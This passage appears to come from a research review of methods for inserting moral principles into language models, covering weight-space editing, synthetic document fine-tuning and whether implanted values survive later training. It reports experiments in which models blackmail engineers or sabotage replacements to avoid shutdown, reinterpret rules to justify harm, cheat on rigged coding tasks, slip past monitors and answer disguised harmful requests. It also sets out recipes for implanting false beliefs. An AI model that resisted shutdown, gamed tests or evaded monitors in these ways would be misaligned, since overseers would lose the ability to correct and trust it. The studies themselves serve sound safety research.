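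Smaller models are less reliable at reading weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got an open model to recognise the games, but when Goworek and colleagues tried the same model 132 times, it was right a little under 40 per cent of the time.

### Understanding weights or compiling a program

People disagree about what these successes show. Maier argues that Astra devised a program that plays Breakout by working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then translated that program into weights. This is a real ability, but it doesn't require understanding weights that training has produced.

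Goworek and colleagues found strong evidence for this view. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's original Breakout network were nonzero. Two language models independently translated one of these networks back into Python, and both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Astra did much worse when the task had no obvious program. Its networks recognised handwritten digits correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a method that compares each image with an average digit and 97 per cent for a trained network.

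In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), language models read the source code of 20 unpublished games and wrote players for them. With a fixed network design, the weights written by the best model solved 56 per cent of the test episodes, while Python programs by the four strongest models solved 97 to 100 per cent. The first step of further training removed most of the written networks' success, and so did random noise of the same size. A principle written into weights this way might not survive the next round of fine-tuning.

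Claims about reading trained weights face a similar objection. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) showed that three lines of code turn a game network's first layer into a heat map that a person can recognise. For Breakout, the map shows the paddle in a row along the bottom. Goworek and colleagues got similar results with networks they had trained themselves on three games. Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole.

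Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on small image classifiers. One had learned a well-known set of ten classes, four vehicles and six animals, but Ahmed had changed the order of its outputs. Claude correctly found which four outputs belonged together but named them according to the usual order, so it labeled automobile and truck as deer and horse. In a network trained on satellite photographs, it labeled the output for trees "frog". A model searching for moral principles could similarly find a real division among acts and mislabel it as a familiar ethical theory.

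The evidence for some understanding of trained weights comes from narrower results. Using a technique that human researchers had published, Astra identified exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models, and later measurements confirmed this. Without any tools, it also repaired a trained controller for a simulated car. The controller had failed all 256 attempts at a jump before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 afterward. Maier considers that measurement solid but points out that it comes from one task and one edit.

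The Qwen repair involved a trained language model but needed no new kind of insight. Goedecke describes it as a standard steering recipe that compares looping with non-looping text and trims the weights that contribute most to the difference. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reproduced the repair with linear programming, a routine method for finding the best values under linear constraints. This took a couple of calculations of about a minute each, compared with about eight hours for Astra, and changed an eighth as many weights. Barry also found that adding a steering vector has the same effect.

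### What this offers for principles

The most systematic test so far, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), has 42 tasks and deducts points for side effects. With G for the improvement as a share of what was possible, D for the loss on other abilities, u for the size of the edit and E for the share of the computing budget used, the score is:

S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1E)

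An edit that achieves half the possible improvement but loses ten points elsewhere scores about 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, before small deductions for size and computing. When writing networks from scratch, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.86. When repairing existing networks, they averaged 0.40 and 0.57, although GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only nine of the 13 tasks. When the network was a language model, no model's repair came close to one fitted by ordinary training.

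Some of the tasks were impossible because they required knowledge the network had never learned, and the right response was to refuse. The Claude models did no better than chance at distinguishing these from difficult but possible tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse. This matters for principles because an engineer may not know whether a model already has a rule that needs a new threshold or has no rule at all. The penalty for side effects would not help much either, because it depends on tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge. After Ji's task substitution, the models broke every small-gap promise, but their factual answers did not change.

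An engineer could use weight-space programming today to write a small network that follows the promise principle, or to change one whose designer had labelled the relevant weights. Lehmann's results suggest that ordinary code would be more reliable for the first task. In an ordinary language model, nobody has yet found the weights that set a moral threshold, and it is doubtful that a language model could find them. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of adapters, one of which made a small model lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases but never worked out what that adapter did. That might be enough to raise an alarm, but an engineer would need to know what a principle is in order to change it.

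Subtracting a direction, as in the Qwen repair, is also the wrong way to change a threshold. The repair needed no exceptions because less looping is better everywhere, but changing a threshold should reverse only the verdicts on cases that fall between the old threshold and the new one.

Ji has proposed a test that would settle some of this. A small language model would learn from ordinary text to always put the commitment first. A separate agent would receive the model's weights and a description of the new policy, but not the test cases. It would then submit an edit and predict which kinds of case would switch. The edit would pass if the model switched above the new threshold in both orders and its scores on small-gap promises, factual questions and other controls each fell by no more than five percentage points.

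Ji has not yet run the editing stage, because the models have to learn the policies first. To check that the new policy can be learned, Ji also trained models on it directly in three set-ups and required at least 90 per cent on every measure. None met this requirement. The best models on large gaps chose the larger group in 77.8 per cent of those cases, but they kept only a third of their small-gap promises. Models from another set-up kept two thirds of those promises but chose the larger group in only 55.6 per cent of large-gap cases.

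## Inserting a principle by training on text that explains it

An engineer who can't find the weights that set a moral threshold can use training to adjust them. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, so the engineer can write text in which the new principle holds and train the model to predict it. For the promise principle, this might include a newspaper column about a cancelled lift, the minutes of a charity meeting on whether helping two more people justifies breaking a pledge, and an essay on why people need to be able to rely on promises. A few thousand documents can cover the principle's scope, its threshold and the reasons for both, whereas a rank-one edit attaches one new answer to one phrase.

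### How document training works

Researchers call this method synthetic document fine-tuning because a language model writes the documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used it to implant false facts in four steps.

1. Describe a world in which the claim is true. The description runs to several paragraphs and includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for instance, it has to settle whether a year is still the same length.
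2. Generate the documents. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them, and finally criticises and revises each one.
3. Dilute them. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.
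4. Train a LoRA adapter on the mixture, which in this study contained 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

Training minimises the same loss as pretraining, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token after "Bake the cake at" is "450" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, −ln p is 4.6. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.1. This loss only rewards predicting the document well, so researchers have to test whether the model believes the content and whether it acts on it.

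### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues tested belief depth, which they define as how far a belief affects related tasks, withstands challenge, and has hidden states like those of true statements. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The most plausible were events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The least plausible contradicted basic science, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. For comparison, they tried two other methods of supplying each fact. One put it in the most convincing of 20 prompts, and the other wrote it into the weights sentence by sentence with AlphaEdit, the editing method that protects existing keys.

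The researchers tested whether the model used a fact by giving it tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both made the model apply most of the facts, though it applied the egregious ones less often. AlphaEdit did poorly, often conveying one aspect of a fact but not a coherent picture. It was designed for single-sentence facts, so this was a demanding test.

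Document training and prompting gave different results on the second measure. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept to it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Letting a smaller reasoning model think for up to about 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference. But whether a model treated a fact as true could depend on the question. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

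The third measure used a probe trained on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and then applied to the implanted facts. An edit succeeded if the probe classified the new claim as true and the original one as false. Prompting and document training usually passed this test, except on the egregious facts.

An ordinary truth probe could miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and truths if it wasn't trained to find one, so Slocum and colleagues also trained adversarial probes, which look for any direction that separates the two. They used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 60 topics, made up of 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true facts and 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included implanted true facts so that the probes couldn't succeed by detecting whatever the model had learned from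 synthetic documents. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the implanted claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Detecting a false fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have relied on that.

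Document training also needs a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of facts, with a tag before each document containing its fact. The model then used new facts placed in the tag, but it gave them up under pressure more often than models trained on documents about those facts.

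### From facts to norms

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they studied isolated facts, not normative beliefs. Only the first of their measures would need little change to apply to principles. For example, a model that had learned the promise principle should use it when drafting a cancellation policy for volunteer drivers, even if nobody mentions promises.

Resistance to challenge is harder to interpret, because a model that revises a principle after a good argument may be reasoning well, unlike one that gives up a true belief because of a bad argument. Truth probes have a more basic problem, because they need examples with agreed labels, and moral principles have no agreed labels.

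Researchers instead restate the norm as a claim about the model. Their documents describe an AI that follows the principle and explain why it does so. Unlike the fact about cakes, this claim is true only if the trained model behaves that way, and a model could learn the description without following the principle.

### The cheese experiment

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents of this kind between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on examples of the behaviour they want. The documents discussed the developer's model specification and the reasons behind it. Examples alone can fit several principles, as the thousand verdicts on promises did, and Li and colleagues hoped the documents would determine which one the model learned.

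Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one specification, this taste came from a preference for affordable and accessible things, and in the other, from a preference for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on the same chats about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

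The documents could have had this effect without changing what the model learned from the cheese chats, since reading about American values might make a model more pro-American anyway. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated these effects by repeating the experiment with and without each kind of training. If T is the share of answers that express the value, the part due to the combination is:

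I = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose T is 0.5 with neither, 0.5 with cheese only, 0.6 with documents only and 0.8 with both. Then I = 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2. The documents add 0.1 by themselves, and another 0.2 by changing what the model learns from the cheese chats. Baines and colleagues measured I in six models:

| Model | Affordability | America |
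|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Six of the twelve effects were clearly above zero, and Gemma's effect for America was marginal. Only Granite, and less certainly Gemma, showed an effect for both values, which is weak support for the claim that the same examples can lead a model to either value. The reproduction is also rough, because Baines and colleagues trained each model once and did not have all the original data and scoring code.

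They found a much larger effect in a setting they designed, where a model assigns trading runs to crews. A fictional Charter sets the procedure. A crew qualifies only if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and further criteria break ties. The Charter is more like a principle than a taste for affordable things is, because it has a threshold and an order of priority. The rival policy is to choose the cheapest crew.

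Baines and colleagues trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one policy or the other. They then gave each version 8,192 examples in which both policies choose the same crew. In new cases where the policies called for different crews, the version trained on the Charter documents followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Training on documents can therefore determine which policy a model follows when its examples fit both, at least when the policies are fictional and the examples are perfectly ambiguous.

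### Harmful actions by AI agents

Li and colleagues also tested the method in a scenario where a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification for this test explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being shut down. The examples in alignment fine-tuning were single answers in ordinary conversations, without tools or emails.

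The comparison baseline used the same kind of examples, with written reasoning, but no documents. Baines and colleagues later measured the released models again. The table gives the percentage of harmful actions, as first reported and as remeasured:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Remeasured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Examples only | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
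| Documents, then examples | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The results hold up, but the benefit of the documents depends heavily on the model. In Qwen2.5, the documents account for most of the improvement. In Qwen3, the examples alone produce most of it, and on the second measurement the documents remove only three more percentage points. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 came close to zero without any documents. Li and colleagues accept that the documents' advantage may therefore disappear when a developer later trains the model extensively on reasoning.

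These models were instruction-tuned before they were trained on the documents, according to replies from the researchers to comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*. The researchers wanted to know whether the method would help with models already in use, so the result is more relevant to editing after training than the word "midtraining" suggests.

### Rules, subrules and reasons

Li and colleagues compared specifications that list rules with ones that explain them. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided the rules into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three came with the same amount of training data.

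Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions compared with bare rules. They differed more in how often a model misused its policies by reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. For example, an agent might cite its duty to protect the company as a reason to sabotage its own replacement. Qwen2.5 misused its policies 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

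An explanation makes this kind of misuse harder because it rules out readings that defeat the rule's purpose. But it may not determine an exact number. "People need to be able to plan around promises" explains why a small gain should not justify breaking one, but it is as consistent with a threshold of four as with three. To teach the promise principle, the documents would also have to state the threshold or describe cases on both sides of it, which is closer to adding subrules. Li and colleagues did not test a specification with both explanations and subrules.

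### Reasons in Claude's training

Anthropic has used these methods on its own products. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. In one set of experiments, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it used blackmail, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime.

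The researchers started with about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces nearly the same temptations and doesn't give in. Training on these reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced new transcripts using temporary instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts the AI made the same choices but discussed its ethical reasons more, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The AI gave its reasons in the visible answer, not in a private chain of thought.

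The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Although these did not resemble the test at all, three million tokens of them reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent. It took around 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on the test to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. Without this step, misconduct was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so better reasons may not explain the whole difference.

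Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who follow it. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in models trained from an earlier checkpoint. The constitution doesn't cover the test scenarios directly, so the model had to apply what it had learned to new situations. When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, the model learned the constitution's content less well. They suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and that chats about invented facts might teach an assistant to make things up.

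Anthropic has applied these techniques to all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. It made other changes to its training in the same period, so the better behaviour of those models can't be attributed to training on explanations alone.

### Spreading too little or too far

A principle should apply to cases that none of the training examples cover. Baines and colleagues tested this with the Charter, which has seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the examples demonstrated only five. The models learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents helped them apply the other two, though not reliably. On cases that depended on those two clauses, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

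Some of this improvement may have come from examples rather than explanation, because many of the documents contained worked cases in which a clerk applied a clause. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. The stories about Claude also show characters making choices, so they too may have taught partly by example. Finding out how much a model can learn from reasons alone would require training it on documents that explain a principle without applying it.

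In another experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4. The training documents described eight main rules of the language, but the later examples used only four. As training on the examples went on, the models used the other four rules less. An engineer who explained the whole promise principle but gave examples of only ordinary promises might similarly weaken the exception for coerced promises.

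A model can also apply a principle too broadly. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used document training and example chats to try to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". The team attributes this to data full of "if X then Y", which can teach a model to always do Y. It suspects that describing how the traits trade off against one another and when not to follow them helps, as its most successful document did, but did not test this separately.

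Document training improved results on most of the team's safety tests, but the team spent many weeks without getting a positive result. Training on the chats alone improved results somewhat on every test.

### Knowing a principle without acting on it

In early versions of the Gemini experiment, the model could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. This is the risk in teaching a principle as a fact about the model. For example, the model may learn as a fact that it keeps promises, but still break them.

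The Charter experiment shows that a model can describe a principle and express support for it while rarely following it. When Baines and colleagues changed only 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2 per cent, so that they favoured the cheapest crew, the model's rate of following the Charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. Yet in ordinary conversation, its answers about the clauses were about as accurate as before, and it was about as likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit. In a related experiment, a Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning to assign crews sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest.

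Kutasov and colleagues found that the experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and to blackmail less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character in the documents. This fits the worry of Hase and colleagues that an edit may change one character a model can play but not another. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

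What a model already associates with an act may matter too. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), document training made a model describe reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) positively, even when challenged. This was meant to keep training on reward hacking from leading to wider misconduct, as it often does, but it failed. Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. After training on reward hacking, only the model that had seen these documents gave consequentialist reasons for moral choices much more often. *Shallow Beliefs* attributes the difference to the second link being new to the model, while the first had to override an existing one. Similarly, the facts that Slocum and colleagues inserted were most fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. A developer that wants to replace an old principle faces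 the harder task of overriding an existing association.

Later training can also weaken what documents have taught, and OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

### What an engineer can take out again

As with any LoRA adapter, an engineer can remove Δ, the change that the documents made to the weights, and can also add it to another version of the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Δ on a model that had only been pretrained and then added it to the finished assistant:

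θ_new = θ_post + Δ

Here θ_post denotes the finished assistant's weights. The result approximates a model trained on the documents before its assistant training, but doesn't require repeating the assistant training.

Nutter and colleagues developed this method because ordinary document training has side effects. Their documents described an AI with a particular habit, such as promoting itself, and mentioned invented companies. After training directly on the documents, the assistant version of Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. With the transferred Δ, the figure was 25 per cent. To see whether the model's preferences had become less definite, they asked it to choose between pairs of items and averaged |2P − 1|, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. An average of 0 would mean that the model was equally likely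 to choose either item in every pair. The average fell from 0.65 to 0.33 after direct training, and to 0.45 with the transferred Δ. Training on documents to install a principle could therefore also make a model less consistent about hundreds of unrelated choices. However, a larger Llama model showed the trained habits much less strongly with the transferred Δ than after direct training.

Δ contains everything the model learned from the documents, including the principle, the reasons, the invented companies and the style. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, removed some of this by training one adapter on text based on Claude's constitution and another on similar text about careful work, then subtracting the second from the first. They could also strengthen or weaken the result by multiplying it by a number. But multiplying the Δ for the promise principle by one half would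 not halve the principle's threshold, and scaling the constitution adapter would affect every part of the constitution at once.

The same subtraction might help isolate a threshold. An engineer could write two sets of documents that differ only in whether the threshold is three or five, train an adapter on each, and subtract the first adapter from the second. If adding the difference to a model with a threshold of three changed its verdicts only when breaking a promise would help three or four more people than keeping it, the engineer would have edited the threshold separately from the rest of the principle. Even then, the change could be spread across every layer the adapters modified, with no single weight representing the threshold.

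## Whether an inserted principle survives further training and pressure

Developers usually keep training a model after inserting a principle. Suppose an engineer has raised the promise principle's threshold from three to five and checked the verdicts. A colleague then trains the model to write better code. A charity uses it to manage a rota of volunteer drivers, where it sends messages and cancels lifts but nobody asks it for moral verdicts. Finally, a user spends ten messages arguing that four stranded hikers are enough to justify leaving Mara's brother at home.

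An inserted principle persists if the model still follows it after further training, in unfamiliar situations, and when faced with long arguments against it. Further training can undermine the principle by changing the weights. The other two leave the weights unchanged but change what the model is processing. An unfamiliar situation produces hidden states unlike those in the training that inserted the principle, and a long argument fills the conversation with text that favours a different verdict.

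Measuring persistence takes a comparison model that had all the same training except for the inserted principle. Let A be the percentage of cases in which the edited model follows the principle and B the percentage for the comparison model, with 0 for before the threat and 1 for after. The share of the effect that remains is:

R = (A₁ − B₁) / (A₀ − B₀)

If the edited model starts at 90 per cent and the other at 30, and they end at 60 and 30, half the effect remains and R is 0.5. If they end at 90 and 85, R is only 0.08, even though the edited model's score hasn't dropped, because the other model has learned nearly the same behaviour from later training.

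### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining on text about AIs behaving badly makes models behave worse. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding synthetic documents to the data for some of them. In these documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total, an AI faces a high-stakes choice. A model trained without them chose the harmful option in 45 per cent of two-option questions, compared with 9 per cent for a model whose documents showed AIs choosing well. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the gap remained. This estimate is rough because the prompts also changed.

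OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents with a larger model and much heavier later training. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that behave well, another on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

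On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on textbook questions that had no matching documents. The versions with good and bad documents scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. The version with good documents did better on a test of blackmail, and the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version with no documents on every chat test, so reading about AI alignment may help whether the documents are good or bad. In tests of AI agents, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

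OpenAI says the effects of the bad documents tended to disappear with reasoning training. But some of the gap on the multiple-choice questions remained after that training, so the documents still had some influence on the weights. The stories may never have taught the model anything that applied to a rigged coding problem, in which case later training had little to erase there.

### Stories and explained specifications

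Kutasov and colleagues found the opposite for documents that explain Claude's constitution. They trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on such documents, then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout the reinforcement learning, both on tests of blackmail and similar misconduct and on questions about the constitution.

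Several differences could explain this:

- **Content.** OpenAI's documents show an AI making one choice and give its reasons for rejecting the alternative. Documents about a constitution also state general principles. Fiction alone can't be the problem, because Kutasov and colleagues used stories too, and these reduced misconduct.
- **Identity.** One of OpenAI's sample documents is about an AI monitor called Astra that reviews another AI's code. A model has no particular reason to treat Astra as a description of itself. The constitution documents are about Claude, and Claude is the character that chat training teaches the model to play.
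- **Later training.** Reinforcement learning for harmlessness rewards much the same behaviour as the constitution. Training on mathematics and code doesn't.
- **Tests.** Blackmail was one of Kutasov and colleagues' main tests, and it was also the chat test on which OpenAI's good documents helped.

The type of later training probably matters a great deal. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on documents about the Charter, the fictional rules for assigning crews, and varied the training that followed while keeping the documents the same. The uplift in following the Charter was 34 per cent when supervised examples came next, but 8 per cent with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Nobody has yet combined both kinds of document with both kinds of reinforcement learning in a single model, which would show how much the documents' content matters.

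### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote a constitution with five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid serious harm, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model has neither of the last two preferences, so those rules make it easy to see what the training added. The model learned the constitution in three stages.

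1. It trained on synthetic documents that described the rules in various settings.
2. It trained, without seeing the constitution, on answers that the original model had written with the constitution in its instructions.
3. It went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a Claude model rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

By the end, it almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. The researchers then trained it to break the rule on harm by rewarding full answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalising answers to the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 per cent of new disguised requests, up from 8 per cent. The models trained on the constitution reached 60 per cent at that point and had caught up by 120 steps. The rule on harm didn't cause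 this delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was about as slow.

The constitution did change how the models reasoned. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the reasoning beforehand included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. One model's reasoning included the claim that a shiv was "just a small weapon", and another's that fraud with stolen credit cards was acceptable because it was not lethal. Under the rule, however, a harmful request stays harmful however the user phrases it. The models had kept the rule but narrowed its scope. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore the refusals.

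Contrary training can also change how much weight a model gives a rule. After Baines and colleagues trained a model on the Charter and then on ambiguous examples, it followed the Charter no matter how much more the correct crew cost. When 2 per cent of the examples favoured the cheapest crew, the model still gave the Charter some weight, but its willingness to follow it fell steeply as the price difference grew.

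Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On programming problems that cannot be solved honestly, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the constitution-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions that rewarded following the constitution made no difference. On one set of these problems, automatic monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

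The constitution's effects lasted better in behaviour that the new training did not reward. On short written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original. The training on harmful requests made the original model lie more, but hardly increased lying in the others. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of training, but the preference for America often faded, even when nothing in the later training opposed it.

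This last result is odd, because one version of the constitution derived every other rule from loyalty to America. A second version said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third gave no reasons. If models trained on the first version had learned the derivation, their taste in cheese should have faded along with their loyalty. None of the three versions consistently helped models keep their preferences, and the reasons made little difference to harmful answers or cheating. Li and colleagues had found that explanations made models less likely to misuse their rules, but they did not then train the models with rewards for misuse. National advantage is also a strange reason for refusing to help with violence, so rules with better reasons might last longer. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version. In the training on harmful answers, half of the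 requests carried the disguise, far more than a developer would include by accident.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Ordinary training can shift a model's values without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during their training as assistants. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. Drift is the change in the average probability of each stance between two points in training.

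Most of the drift came from supervised fine-tuning, often very early on. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, instead raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 0.15. The models were picking up the slant of the data, since about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to instil values.

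Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on preferences rarely changes these values, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard data sets usually take similar positions. Their figures are less clear-cut, since the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with one common method and 0.27 with another, more than training on Alpaca had changed the answers on immigration.

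When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, the result depended on the method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs themselves, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) barely changed it. PPO maximises:

E[r] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. D measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the penalty for moving. A large β protects what the model has already learned, so it would help preserve a principle inserted before this stage but make it harder to replace one during the stage.

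These are average positions on topics, not principles, but an engineer who inserts the promise principle before supervised fine-tuning still has good reason to check how the fine-tuning data treat promises.

### Inserting values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue that values last longer if a model learns them from the beginning. They had another model add a comment to each of about 10 per cent of the documents in a pretraining set. The comments average 53 tokens and are in the voice of an assistant that reflects on the text and cites articles of a written constitution. A special marker precedes each comment, and the same marker later introduces the assistant's replies in chat.

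They then pretrained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They trained two of the models on the comments from the start, and repeated the comments at the end for one of those two. They trained a third on the comments only in the final stage of pretraining, and left the comments out for the other two. They fine-tuned all five as assistants in the same way.

In moral dilemmas unlike the training data, a model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than one trained on them late. Adding the comments late was enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

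Minder and colleagues also used the dilemmas to rank 16 values by how often each model favoured them, and compared the rankings with the constitution. Since the constitution doesn't rank values, they had Claude Fable 5 sort them into a top group of four, including truthfulness and privacy, a middle group of eight, and a bottom group of four, including creativity. This settles the order of any two values from different groups:

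4 × 8 + 4 × 4 + 8 × 4 = 80 pairs

The two models trained with the comments from the start ordered 75 and 65 per cent of these pairs correctly. The other three ordered 28 to 32 per cent correctly, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

No single model's result differs significantly from chance, so the difference is less decisive than it looks. The 80 pairs come from only 16 values, and each value in the top group appears in 12 pairs, so moving privacy from first place to last would change the score by 15 percentage points. The two better rankings are very similar, so comparing them gives little evidence about which of the two recipes is better. The shift in priorities did not appear in smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters.

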